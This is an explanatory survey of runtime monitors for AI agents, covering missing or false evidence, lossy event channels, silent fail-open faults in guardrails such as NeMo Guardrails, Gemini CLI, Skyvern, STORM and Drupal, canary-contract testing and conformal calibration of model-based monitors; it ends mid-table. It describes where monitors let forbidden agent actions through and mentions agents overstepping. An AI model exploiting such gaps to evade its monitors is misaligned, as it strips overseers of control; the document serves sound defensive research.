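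The gap also doesn't show what the missing record contained. Number 42 may have been an approval for "orders" or for some other database, so the monitor can report a sensor fault but can't determine whether the agent had permission. If records can arrive out of order, number 42 may only be late, and a monitor that reports every gap immediately will sometimes report a loss that didn't happen.

Numbering the records does not reveal a false one. If somebody enters an approval that nobody gave, or names the wrong database, the ticket system still assigns the record the next number. If a manager approves a deletion in a chat message and never opens a ticket, the numbers show no gap, because the system never assigned one to that approval.

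AgenticRV, Ferrando's monitoring system, numbers events as they arrive. If there is a gap in the numbers of the events it delivers to a monitor, it marks that monitor as desynchronised, so that the system doesn't silently rely on an outdated state. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't detect the loss of an event before it reaches AgenticRV, such as an approval lost on its way from the ticket system.

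### When a gate has enough evidence

Diagnosability allows *D* steps for the evidence to come in, whereas a gate must answer while the request is waiting. Ferrando gives a condition for this case. Let *H* be the set of traces that can occur in a deployment, and let *b(τ)* be the correct answer for the trace *τ*, for example whether the request at its end is safe. The monitor's observations are sufficient for *b* if

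*for all τ and τ′ in H: obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′)*

In words, any two traces that produce the same observation have the same correct answer. Ferrando proves that this condition holds exactly when some function gives the correct answer from the observation alone. If such a function exists, it gives the same answer for any two traces with the same observation, and that answer is correct for both, so the condition holds. Conversely, if the condition holds, pick any trace that produces a given observation and let the function return the correct answer for that trace. The choice doesn't matter, because all traces with that observation have the same correct answer.

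The proof doesn't show how to build the monitor, but the condition helps in deciding what information a monitor can do without. For example, the monitor doesn't need the password a person used to log in and approve a deletion, provided that a trusted component has checked the password and passes on the result. The monitor needs the name of the database, though, because approvals for "orders" and "logs" require different answers. What it needs also depends on *H*. The ticket records may be sufficient if the company assumes that records never get lost, but they aren't once *H* includes traces with lost records.

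When there isn't enough evidence to tell a violation from a faulty observation, a gate can still block every doubtful request. Ferrando points out that this may stop safe requests along with unsafe ones, and that it doesn't help tell violations from faulty observations.

The mistakes in his experiment with LangGraph approvals and MCP reports came from views that do not meet this condition. The last column lists the cases that the monitor could not distinguish.

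| What the monitor received | Unsafe reports let through (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) | Cases that looked the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events from both protocols, with the incident's identity | 0 | 0 | None that needed different answers |
| The same events without the identity | 1 | 0 | An approval for incident A followed by a report on A, or by a report on B |
| MCP events only | 0 | 2 | A report with approval and one without |

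Erasing the identity let through only one unsafe report because the other five were unsafe for other reasons. Some had no approval for any incident, and a second monitor, which checked each report's text and destination, rejected the rest. The bottom row shows zero only because the monitor in that row blocked every report. Ferrando recorded no monitor or delivery failures in any of these runs, so judging by error counts alone, all three arrangements would have seemed to work equally well.

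In a separate experiment, a monitor had to stop reports that contained a secret, but it received only a yes-or-no label, which was wrong in one scripted case. The monitor couldn't have detected the error from what it received. A second monitor read the text itself and caught the secret. Over 34 decisions, six of them about unsafe requests, each monitor on its own let two unsafe requests through. Together they let none through and blocked none of the 28 safe ones. Ferrando wrote the cases to test these differences between the monitors, so the results don't indicate how often a second monitor would help in practice. They do illustrate how comparing a record, such as the label, with evidence from another source can reveal that it is false.

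### Missing is not the same as false

A conventional LTL monitor treats a fact that is absent from an event as false, so if an approval record doesn't arrive, the monitor treats the approval as not given. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) replaces each fact with two, one for "it is true" and one for "it is false". If neither arrives, the value is unknown.

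Their worked example is a simulated rover that inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. One rule forbids the rover to abort its mission and return to base unless there is gamma radiation. The rover detects gamma radiation and correctly returns, but the monitor can't distinguish gamma from alpha and beta radiation, so it doesn't receive the gamma reading. A conventional monitor therefore returns "violated", the same error as with the lost approval ticket. The opposite mistake also occurs. Another rule is satisfied if the rover at some point inspects a barrel without a cut and moves on to the next. The conventional monitor returns "satisfied" although the barrel has a cut, because it can't distinguish cuts from rust and receives neither.

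Ferrando and Malvone's monitor asks three questions about the possible continuations of a trace. Could one of them satisfy the rule, as far as the monitor will be able to observe? Could one violate it? Could one leave it undefined, because an observation that matters is missing? The answers give six possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Could be satisfied | Could be violated | Could be undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
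| Satisfied | Yes | No | No |
| Violated | No | Yes | No |
| Undefined | No | No | Yes |
| Unknown, but never violated | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unknown, but never satisfied | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule about gamma radiation now gets "unknown, but never satisfied". The monitor could still detect a clear violation at a later step, but it can no longer establish that the rover obeyed the rule throughout, because one step will remain undecided. The rule about barrels gets "unknown, but never violated". An operator can act on these verdicts, for example by sending the rover back for another picture.

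"Undefined" means that a necessary observation is missing from the past, so later events can't settle the matter, as they still might with LTL3's "inconclusive". It also differs from a monitor error, since the monitor has worked correctly and computed that it lacks the evidence.

Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor returns "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with complete information would return the same verdict. The proof assumes that observations may be missing but are never false, so a forged approval would defeat this monitor too. At the deletion gate, an adapter could send "approved" or "not approved", or send nothing if its lookup fails, and the monitor would handle the failed lookup well. But if the ticket system itself has lost the record, it will answer "not approved", and the monitor will treat that answer as true.

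The monitor can also use a budget to make distinctions it otherwise can't, which is what "rational" in the title refers to. Each distinction uses a set amount of the budget. In the example, separating cuts from rust takes 2 units and separating the kinds of radiation takes 3. With a budget of 2, the monitor can confirm that the rover found a cut and then issued a warning.

A more flexible version can use its budget again in each time window. A budget of 3 is too small to make both distinctions at once, so it distinguishes the kinds of radiation in one window and cuts from rust in the next. In the example, this order exposes a violation that the reverse order would have missed. The two distinctions had equal estimated benefits, so the order was set by a tie-breaking rule that prefers the larger group of confusable facts. For a deletion gate, the comparable step would be a second lookup in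 another copy of the ticket records, which would delay the request.

### Monitoring over an unreliable channel

Events go missing for many reasons. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *Uncertainty in runtime verification*, list faulty instrumentation, imprecise measurements and badly configured access rights, among others. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) gives an example of deliberate loss, in which real-time systems drop monitoring work to meet their deadlines. Events can also arrive late or out of order, as do messages to Earth from the Mars Science Laboratory rover, some of which are days late (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021, *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*).

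Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, define four elementary ways a channel can change a trace. It can drop an event (loss), swap two neighbouring events (reordering), repeat an event (stutter), or replace one event with another (corruption). Longer distortions combine these.

Kauffman and colleagues ask what a verdict is still worth after such a change. A rule is *immune* to a kind of change if the change never affects the verdict. Immunity is a lot to ask, so they also define a *trustworthy* verdict, one that is guaranteed to be correct even if the change has occurred. For three rules from the running example, these verdicts are trustworthy:

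| Rule | Loss | Reordering | Stutter | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete | "Violated" | All | All | None |
| Someone eventually approves | "Satisfied" | All | All | None |
| No deletion before approval | None | Only "inconclusive" | All | None |

An entry of "all" in the table means the rule is immune. "Never delete" isn't immune to loss, because losing the record of a deletion turns "violated" into "inconclusive". But a "violated" verdict is still trustworthy, since loss can't create a record of a deletion that didn't happen. Loss undermines a verdict only if the verdict depends on a record not having arrived. The rule that matters most here, no deletion before approval, does badly because it depends on both the presence and the absence of records.

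A monitor does better if only some events can go missing. Suppose every deletion request reaches the gate and only approvals can get lost. A verdict of "satisfied" is then trustworthy, because the approval that arrived was real and no deletion came before it. A verdict of "violated" is still unreliable, because an approval may have been lost. A gate that blocks on "violated" would stop every unapproved deletion, along with some that a person had approved. If people can also withdraw an approval, and the withdrawal gets lost, the gate may let a deletion through after the approval was withdrawn.

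Kauffman and colleagues prove that a rule immune to a single change of some kind is immune to any number of such changes, and that the same holds for trustworthy verdicts, so checking one change is enough. They also give an algorithm that tests a rule for immunity and conclude that many of the most common rules can be monitored over unreliable channels. Researchers had defined immunity and trustworthiness in several ways that don't seem to be equivalent, which is partly why Ferguson and colleagues built their framework.

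When a monitor knows that something is missing, it can try every possible replacement, which is one of the families of methods in the survey by Taleb and colleagues. If every record is an approval and nobody can withdraw one, the monitor can still judge some requests despite the gap at number 42. A request to delete "sessions" is fine whatever record 42 contained, because record 41 already permits it. If the agent asks to delete "orders", the monitor has no definite verdict, because one replacement permits the request and another doesn't.

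Further assumptions can rule out some of the replacements. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring Under Uncertainties and Assumptions* describes a method in which the user states assumptions about the run and the monitor uses them to reach more precise verdicts from incomplete inputs. Suppose the ticket system doesn't allow approval for deleting a database without a backup, and the monitor has reliable evidence that "orders" has none. Then number 42 can't have been an approval for "orders", and the monitor can return "violated" despite the gap. If a bug sometimes makes the ticket system skip that check, the verdict may be wrong, and the monitor couldn't detect the error.

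Other methods estimate the probability of a violation. In *Monitoring with uncertainty*, Bartocci and Grosu (2013) use a statistical model of a program's behaviour to fill in the gaps left when its monitor is temporarily switched off to save computing power. For the request to delete "orders", a similar model might estimate from past tickets that number 42 had a 5% chance of being the missing approval. Such estimates would help someone with twenty alarms to investigate start with the most likely violation. They wouldn't establish what happened in this run, and the 5% would mean little if people had recently changed how they use the ticket system.

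## How do monitors of AI agents fail in practice?

When an approval record gets lost, the monitor has too little evidence to judge the deletion. In real agent software, the evidence can also reach the monitoring code, which then drops it or fails to act on the verdict. Two studies from October 2026 examine such failures. Liao reproduced 18 of them in software for building and checking language-model applications. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the checks around 496 model calls in 40 open-source agents with the checks each call needed.

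### A match that blocked nothing

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for putting checks, called rails, around a language model. One rail searches the model's output for forbidden patterns of text. In the version Liao tested, the rail's detector found a forbidden pattern and returned a record with *is_match* set to true, but the toolkit still let the output through.

Separate pieces of code found the pattern and blocked the output. Between them, a small function called an output mapping had to translate the detector's result into a decision, and this detector had no such function. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping* documents the toolkit's fallback for that situation:

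- If the result is true or false, "true" means allowed.
- If the result is a number, anything below 0.5 means blocked.
- Any other result means allowed.

The detector's record is neither a truth value nor a number, so the last rule would explain why the toolkit allowed the text.

The rule for true and false can also fail when a detector with no mapping returns "true" for unsafe text. The toolkit will then block harmless output and let unsafe output through. Developers would probably notice this within minutes, because most output is harmless. A rail that never blocks anything is much harder to notice, because a working rail also blocks nothing while the model behaves well.

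The repair added a mapping that blocks the output whenever there is a match, as NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions* documents. NVIDIA later removed the fallback rules. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 no longer accepts output mappings. Built-in rails now return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform (rewrite) the text. The toolkit doesn't infer a decision from any other kind of result, as NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* explains.

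Similar faults remain possible. A developer who writes a custom rail must also write the step that stops the output after a "block" decision, and could forget to. The toolkit also doesn't apply rewrites to text that it streams to the user while the model is still writing, so if a rail relies on rewriting to remove credit card numbers, they will stay in the stream.

### Canary contracts

Patches like this one are easy to find in a project's history, but a patch doesn't prove that a monitor was failing. The developers may have added a feature or tidied up the code. Liao therefore confirms each failure with a test called a canary contract:

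1. Take the version of the software just before a public repair and the version just after it.
2. Establish from tests, documentation or the developers' discussions that they meant the monitor to cover this kind of case.
3. Choose a harmless marker that the monitor ought to catch, such as the name of a forbidden tool or a made-up login key, and place it only on the path that the repair changed.
4. Run both versions. Check whether the marker reaches the monitor and, if the monitor can act, whether the right decision follows.

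The test confirms a failure if the old version fails one of these checks and the new version passes it.

Where the tester places the marker in step 3 matters more than the marker itself. For example, the framework around the database agent might start sending several tool calls in one batch while the monitor still reads only the field for single calls. To expose this fault, a tester puts a forbidden deletion only in the batch. If the deletion were also in the old field, the monitor would catch it there and the test would pass without exposing the fault. For the same reason, a general attack prompt that appears in every field is a poor test of a monitor's connections.

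Step 4 needs both checks because a monitor can receive the evidence and still have no effect. The detector in the old version of NeMo Guardrails found the pattern, so that version passes the first check and fails only the second. Liao compared full canary contracts with simpler tests on five of the cases. The software's ordinary functional tests passed in all five. Checking only what the monitor received was not enough in the NeMo case or in one from Haystack, another framework for language-model applications.

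A canary contract compares two known versions in a controlled setting. It can keep an old fault from returning in a new release, but checking whether a monitor works while guarding a live agent requires a different kind of test.

### Four ways to lose the evidence

Liao groups the 18 cases into four families according to the first broken link between the evidence and the decision.

In the *carrier* family of failures, the monitor reads a different object from the one that carries the evidence. Invariant, a tool that checks agent traces against policies, reports a violation only if the tool call is still pending. In the reproduced case, the forbidden call was nested inside a message. The analyser matched the call, but the software had marked only the message as "pending". The next step found no mark on the call and discarded the violation.

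In the *adapter* family, the monitor produces a correct result that never turns into an action. The NeMo case belongs here.

*Authority* failures occur when two records describe the same event and the monitor relies on the wrong one. For example, a message may contain both harmless text and a structured request to use a tool. If the framework acts on the request but the monitor reads only the text, the monitor won't flag the request even if it is unsafe.

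*Surface* failures occur when the framework accepts a new kind of input or creates some of its data after the check has run. For example, a monitor may inspect the field *messages* while an application sends the same request through a newer field, *input*. The application works normally, but the monitor examines an empty field. Images and streamed text have caused the same problem.

There are five carrier cases, five adapter cases, and four in each of the other families. They come from 11 groups of projects, with code in Python, TypeScript, Java and C#. In 14 cases, the failure reached a point where the software should have enforced something, for example by blocking text or pausing for a person's approval. The other four cases affected evidence for later evaluation or for people observing the system.

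These counts don't show how common such failures are. Liao started from repairs that developers had published and kept only failures that he could reproduce exactly, so the collection can't include faults that nobody has found. A check of 55 randomly chosen code changes confirmed no cases. A later search of 300 recent change requests for relevant terms left 27 candidates, of which one was confirmed and three were still under investigation. These results don't give a failure rate either, because most changes to a project have nothing to do with its monitors.

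Liao attributes the cases to frameworks changing underneath their monitors. That is plausible, but the tests don't establish it. They compare a failing version with a repaired one, and Liao didn't show in any of the 18 cases that an earlier version had worked. Eight of the cases involve newly supported inputs that the monitor had never covered. A developer might call these unfinished features, but a user who assumed that the monitor covered everything would be no better off.

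### Having checks and having the right ones

Weng and colleagues found faults without needing a repair. They studied *call sites*, the places in a program where it sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. Each call site needs a *contract*: conditions that must hold before the call, instructions the request must contain, and limits on which replies the program may accept. For example, if a model picks the agent's next tool, the program should accept only a tool it offered.

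A missing check leaves no trace in the code. To find missing checks, Weng and colleagues used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to write two contracts for each job that a call site does. One agent derived the *expected contract* from a description of the job, without seeing the code. It could include a constraint only if it could name a concrete failure that would happen without that constraint. Another agent extracted the *implemented contract* from the code, without seeing the expected contract. A further agent compared the two contracts. Three of the researchers reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgements.

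Of the call sites studied, 82% have checks in code both before and after the call, but only 26 of the 492 sites with a usable expected contract, or 5.3%, satisfy all of it. The median site satisfies a third of its contract. Programs often check whether a reply has the right format without checking whether its content is acceptable. Codewhale, a coding agent, checks whether a reply contains a marker for code that it should run, but never whether anyone approved running it. In one test, the model mentioned the marker while refusing a malicious request, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the model's explanation as a program.

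The 5.3% sounds worse than it is, because a site fails if it misses a single constraint. Across all sites, the code fully met 37% of the expected constraints. A site with four constraints, each met independently with that probability, would meet all four only about 2% of the time. Analysts also relied on judgement to draw up the expected contracts, and others might have written somewhat different ones.

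Most of the gaps are also harmless. Weng and colleagues judged 290 of the 1,697 gaps to be technically exploitable. For 114 of these, enforcing the missing constraint would block or narrow the route to harm. The 114 gaps came from 60 distinct mechanisms, 38 of which produced the bad outcome when the researchers tested them.

The 5.3% figure covers all call sites, most of which do work other than monitoring, such as writing text or choosing tools. At 50 sites, the program uses a model's classification or score to decide what runs next, and some of these only answer ordinary questions such as whether a step succeeded. But of the call sites whose output steers the program or runs as code, only 5.8% satisfied their whole contract, hardly better than the rest, so developers don't seem to put better checks where mistakes would matter more.

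One pattern among the gaps, *fail-open handling*, is directly relevant to monitors. The program receives an invalid reply or none at all and continues with a default value. Weng and colleagues found 146 such gaps in 30 of the 40 agents. This pattern also accounts for 57 of the 130 cases where the code permits exactly what the contract forbids.

The category includes more than fail-open gates. JARVIS, for example, is included even though it makes no tool call unless the model's reply contains a "yes", which is a fairly safe default. Only 23 of the 146 gaps were technically exploitable, and closing the gap would have narrowed the route to harm in only one case. However, the researchers excluded gaps that arise only in a non-default configuration, and they looked for harm that starts with an attacker or a mistake by the model. That count could easily miss a safety monitor that users have to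 switch on and that fails when its own model is unavailable.

### A policy check that turns failures into approvals

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, has a monitor of this kind. Users can turn on a policy enforcer, which sends a proposed tool call and a security policy to a language model. The model must allow the call, deny it, or leave the decision to the user. If nobody has written a policy for the tool, the enforcer sends an empty one, so the model has no rule on which to base a denial.

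If the database agent ran behind this enforcer and requested *delete(orders)*, these would be some of the possible outcomes:

| What happens | What the enforcer returns |
|---|---|
| The model allows the deletion | Allow |
| The model denies it in a readable reply | Deny |
| The model denies it, but the code can't parse the reply | Allow |
| The model's reply is empty | Allow |
| The request to the model fails | Allow |

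Weng and colleagues count six return paths in the code. Five allow the call, and the one that can stop the deletion requires a reply that the code can parse.

Two guards further along should catch such failures. Both fail closed, meaning they block the action if a checker throws an exception, the usual way for code to signal that an operation has failed. But the enforcer first converts every failure into an ordinary "allow", so no exception reaches the guards and they never block an action for this reason.

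The guards themselves work correctly, but they receive the same "allow" whether the model approved the deletion or never answered. Under Ferrando's condition for sufficient evidence, no guard could give the right response in both cases, so adding a third guard in the same position would not help. The enforcer itself has to report its failures as errors instead of approvals.

NeMo Guardrails had similar faults. Before version 0.24.0, according to NVIDIA, the toolkit could treat a content-safety model's reply as a successful check even when it had failed to parse the reply. A service for checking messages could also return a pass when the requested checks could not run on those messages. The toolkit now reports both failures, and one of its two engines distinguishes a policy block from a check that failed to run. That engine also now blocks streamed output if a check of it fails, though blocking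 may not be the right response to every failed check.

The same gate can fail open on some errors and closed on others. STORM, a program that researches and writes encyclopaedia-style articles, uses a model to decide whether a user's topic is appropriate. The model is supposed to reply with "Yes." or with "No." and a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer. But if the call to the model throws an exception, STORM rejects the topic. Testing the gate only by disconnecting the model would therefore suggest that it fails closed, and would miss the cases where it fails open.

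### Verdicts that change nothing

Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, has a policy engine that judges its actions. Weng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get the agent to make a click that the policy forbids. The policy engine denied the click in all five runs, but the code that carries out the agent's actions never reads the decision. The attack succeeded in four runs, and something other than the denial must have stopped it in the fifth.

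Skyvern's monitor has everything it needs and produces the right verdict, but that verdict isn't used to block the agent's actions. The developers may have intended the policy engine only to observe, as monitors in shadow mode do. In that case the monitor is working as designed, and the danger is that someone will assume it blocks unsafe actions.

Weng and colleagues triggered 38 mechanisms and reported them all to the projects' maintainers, with patches. On copies of the software, the patches stopped the original attack in every case, but they closed the gap completely for 23 of the 38. Many of the others would need either a judgement about meaning that a simple rule can't make or a stronger sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). Each project's maintainers decide whether to adopt the patches.

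Of the 22 mechanisms that did not trigger, 15 did no harm because the language model, or a safety layer at the service that hosts it, refused to produce the dangerous output, but the program's own check was still inadequate. These agents have a faulty monitor and a model that behaves well for now, so switching models could expose the fault without any change to the code. The trigger tests used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so they can't show how often each fault would cause harm with the model an agent normally uses.

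A monitor can return a verdict without checking anything. The AI module of Drupal, a system for running websites, has a guardrail that searches text for patterns such as email addresses. In March 2026, ajv009 reported that this guardrail passes all model output without running the search (*RegexpGuardrail::processOutput() unconditionally returns a PassResult without ever running the configured regex pattern*). A ready-made configuration uses four of these guardrails to protect email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and bank account numbers. It is described as covering both what users send and what the model returns, but it checks only what users send.

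ajv009 wrote the report with AI assistance, but the function it quotes is a single statement that anyone can check. The statement returns a pass along with a note that checking output is "not applicable" to this guardrail. The author of the code apparently knew that no check took place and had to choose some return value.

Gemini CLI has a similar known fault in its policy engine, where users write fixed rules about which tools the agent may use. Google's *Policy engine* warns that rules stored in a project's own folder currently have no effect. A developer who puts a rule against deletions there and misses the warning will believe the agent can't delete anything.

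### Which faults are silent

The cases divide among the three kinds of fault as follows:

| Case | Kind of fault | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant, nested tool call | Sensor fault | The "pending" mark was missing from the call |
| Harmless text next to a tool request | Sensor fault | The monitor read the wrong record |
| Request in a new input field | Sensor fault | The monitor received an empty field |
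| NeMo Guardrails, forbidden pattern | Logic fault | The match never became a block |
| Skyvern, forbidden click | Logic fault | The denial never reached the gate |
| STORM, lowercase "no" | Logic fault | The code took a rejection for approval |
| Drupal, model output | Logic fault | The guardrail returned a pass without a check |
| Gemini CLI, rules in a project folder | Logic fault | The engine ignored the rules |
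| Gemini CLI, failed request or unreadable reply | Monitor error | The enforcer turned the failure into "allow" |
| NeMo Guardrails, unreadable safety reply | Monitor error | The toolkit counted the failure as a pass |

Some of these labels depend on what counts as part of the monitor. For example, if Invariant's monitor includes the code that attaches the "pending" mark, then the monitor itself lost the mark and the case is a logic fault. The description in the last column is more useful than the label to anyone making the repair.

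Every case in the table is also a silent fault. Even the two monitor errors were silent, because the surrounding code replaced each error with a favourable verdict before anyone could see it. Otherwise, a crash or an unreadable reply should be the easiest fault to notice.

Liao left out crashes and monitors that failed closed, so his cases were bound to be silent and don't show that most monitor faults are. Some faults are loud, such as the lost approval record that makes a gate block a permitted deletion. But people complain when a monitor blocks their work, and somebody then looks for the cause. A silent fault can last until a person happens to read the code or the agent does something the monitor should have caught.

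The company that runs the database agent might have a rule to investigate the monitor, or stop the agent, whenever an alarm goes off. None of the ten faults in the table would trigger that rule.

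## How can a monitor built from a language model report that it does not know?

Many agent monitors, including Gemini CLI's policy enforcer, depend on a language model's judgement. Some are classifiers that return a score, and others are language models that write a short reply such as "allow" or "deny". Neither kind can return "inconclusive" unless a developer adds that option. A logical monitor derives this verdict from its rule, but a language-model monitor needs a statistical substitute, usually a range of scores in which its judgements are wrong too often to act on.

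### From a score to a third verdict

In the running example, suppose approval tickets contain free text. One ticket reads "fine to clear out the old order tables", and the agent asks to delete "orders". A language model reads both and returns 0.55 as the probability that the ticket covers this deletion. The gate allows only requests that score at or above a threshold, here 0.9, so it blocks this one.

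Choosing a threshold is easier if the monitor is *calibrated*, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. Of the requests that a calibrated monitor scores at 0.9, 90% have approval. If allowing an unapproved deletion is 99 times as bad as blocking an approved one, the gate should allow a request only when the probability that it has approval is above 99%. If only 85% of the requests that score 0.99 have approval, a threshold of 0.99 will let through far more unapproved deletions than the company intended.

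A monitor can be well calibrated and still useless. If 99% of requests have approval, a monitor that gives every request a 0.99 probability of approval is perfectly calibrated but can't pick out the unapproved ones. A monitor can also separate the two groups perfectly with poorly calibrated scores, for example by giving every approved request 0.51 and every unapproved one 0.50.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

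A second threshold lets the gate return a third verdict, abstention. The gate might block requests that score below 0.2, allow those that score at least 0.9, and abstain on those in between. It would then abstain on the request to delete "orders".

This differs from "inconclusive" in LTL3. Once the agent requests the deletion, either somebody has approved it or nobody has, so the logical verdict is already "satisfied" or "violated". The 0.55 comes from the ambiguous wording of the ticket, which later events in the run won't clarify, though another document, a better model or a call to the person who wrote it might. Conversely, if the agent copies a database before anyone has approved a deletion, the logical verdict is "inconclusive", while a language model may score the copy as almost certainly harmless. The band also moves when someone changes the thresholds or the model, whereas the logical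 verdict depends only on the rule and the trace.

### Choosing the threshold with conformal risk control

Numbers like 0.2 and 0.9 are guesses until somebody tests them on cases with known answers. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses such cases to choose a threshold with a guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to a monitor that checks a language model's output while the model is still producing it. The monitor receives a safety score at each step and raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold λ. A higher λ is therefore stricter. To limit missed alarms, the method works as follows:

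1. Collect a calibration set of *n* past runs that were unsafe.
2. Define a loss for each run, with a fixed maximum *B*. Here the loss is 1 if the monitor never raises an alarm and 0 if it does, so *B* = 1. A stricter threshold must never increase the loss.
3. For each candidate threshold, calculate the average loss *R̂(λ)* over the calibration set.
4. Choose the least strict threshold that satisfies

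*n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α*

where α is the target. With 999 runs and a target of 5%, the condition becomes 0.999 × *R̂(λ)* + 0.001 ≤ 0.05, so the average calibration loss may be at most about 4.9%. In whole runs, the monitor may miss 49 of the 999.

The extra term accounts for the next unsafe run, which the monitor has yet to judge. The method assumes that this run and the 999 calibration runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. If the method could use all 1,000 runs to choose a threshold that allows 50 misses, the new run would have at most a 50 in 1,000 chance of being missed. But the new run's scores aren't available yet, so the method counts it as a miss at any threshold, which leaves 49 misses for the calibration runs. Counting the new run as a miss can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never misses more runs.

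The adjustment has more effect on small sets. Anthropic had 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. With that many unsafe runs, the method allows one miss, whereas an unadjusted limit of 5% would allow two. With fewer than 19 unsafe runs, no threshold satisfies the condition, even one that catches every run.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new runs, so one unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold that misses more than 5%. Schirmer and colleagues also use a stricter method that keeps the miss rate below the target for all but a small, chosen share of calibration sets. This method needs a more cautious threshold and usually more data.

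Neither method also limits false alarms. A monitor that stops every run misses no unsafe runs, but it also blocks every safe one. To limit false alarms, a developer can calibrate on safe runs and pick the highest threshold that satisfies the condition. Using both kinds of threshold creates a middle band in which the monitor abstains. The lower threshold limits how many safe runs the monitor blocks, and the upper one limits how many unsafe runs it allows. If the score separates safe from unsafe runs poorly, the band is wide and the monitor abstains often.

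In some tasks, a useful threshold may not exist. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested 716 configurations in which a model could abstain. At strict targets, conformal risk control could certify only 51 to 80 of them, depending on the statistical bound. On a set of open questions where the base error rate was 80%, it certified nothing, even with a target of 20%.

The guarantee fails if new runs stop resembling the calibration runs. That can happen when the company updates the agent's model or adds a tool, or when an attacker looks for requests that score well. It also happens when an adapter starts losing approval records, because the monitor then receives inputs that the calibration set didn't contain. Wrong labels in the calibration set also weaken the guarantee, because the method treats them as correct.

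It also matters whether a monitor is calibrated on single steps or on whole runs. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of steps, independently, will raise at least one in about 40% of safe 50-step runs. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this problem by counting whole runs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines monitors that read a model's internal activity, lists the unit of deployment among the things that must match before a score supports a claim about an agent.

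### What the CRC Monitor achieved

Schirmer and colleagues tested this design, called the CRC (conformal risk control) Monitor, on mathematical solutions and on conversations. In the mathematical test, a separate model scored each step of solutions by two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. They compared the CRC Monitor with e-valuator, a more complex method that uses the whole history of scores. In their main experiments, they limited false alarms.

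The false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit on average. The CRC Monitor flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps, earlier than e-valuator, but e-valuator caught somewhat more wrong solutions. When Schirmer and colleagues limited misses instead, the miss rate also stayed within its limit, but low miss rates led to many false alarms, especially on Claude's solutions, which were mostly correct.

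How much the monitor caught depended most on the quality of the scores. On FineHarm, a dataset of harmful text, the scores came from a model trained to detect such text, and the monitor caught nearly everything. On Anthropic's Red Teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, the scores came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. At a false-alarm limit of 20%, the CRC Monitor caught only about 32% of the harmful conversations and e-valuator caught 54%, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*. The false-alarm guarantee held in both cases, so meeting it doesn't show that a monitor catches much.

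None of these tests involved an agent that used tools. A deletion is also harder to handle than a long text, because one step can do all the damage, so stopping after half of the steps may be too late.

### Signs that the monitor is out of its depth

Some signs can justify an abstention even when the score is high, such as input unlike anything in the monitor's training or calibration data. Flehmig and colleagues make detecting this *out-of-distribution* input the first layer of their framework for monitoring agents, and they distinguish two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but the right answer follows the same pattern, as when people start writing tickets in German. In a semantic shift, the categories themselves change, as when the agent gets a tool that transfers ownership of a database and the monitor has learned only about reading, copying and deleting.

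The second kind is more serious, but a detector may flag both, including many inputs that a robust monitor would handle correctly. An alert also doesn't show what effect the novelty will have. Flehmig and colleagues therefore add a second layer that gives a human operator information about the system's internal workings.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, go further and argue that researchers should test such monitors on how well they detect wrong predictions. Whether input is familiar doesn't determine whether it is safe. In the lost approval example, a deletion request with no ticket looks ordinary, so a detector of unfamiliar input has nothing unfamiliar to detect.

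Disagreement is another sign that a monitor does not know. A developer can run the same monitor several times, or ask different models, and have the monitor abstain if the answers differ, rather than take a vote. Varying details that shouldn't matter also helps. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Reconstructed* that moving the words "credit card details" to another place in a request could reverse a guard model's verdict.

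Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because they can make the same mistakes. If two detectors each miss 5% of leaked secrets and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of leaked secrets get past both. If they miss the same secrets, 5% do. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the probability of a violation that hold however the detectors' errors are related.

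A third sign is truncated context. A language model can read only a limited amount of text, so the software around the monitor may cut off the start of a long session. If the approval was in the part removed, the monitor judges the deletion without it. The software can easily detect the truncation because it made the cut, and it should note the truncation in the verdict.

The model's confidence is a poor substitute for an explicit flag that it does not know. Lek and colleagues showed guard models the beginning of a request and added 10% of the text at a time. The models often jumped from low confidence to near-certainty that the request was unsafe as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared, before they had received the rest. Even with the full text, several models did worse when the text was long and the decisive words came early.

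### Abstention is different from an unreadable reply

A monitor that abstains has processed its input and produced a judgement that the software can read. An empty or unreadable reply is a monitor error, not an abstention.

| Output | What the software should record |
|---|---|
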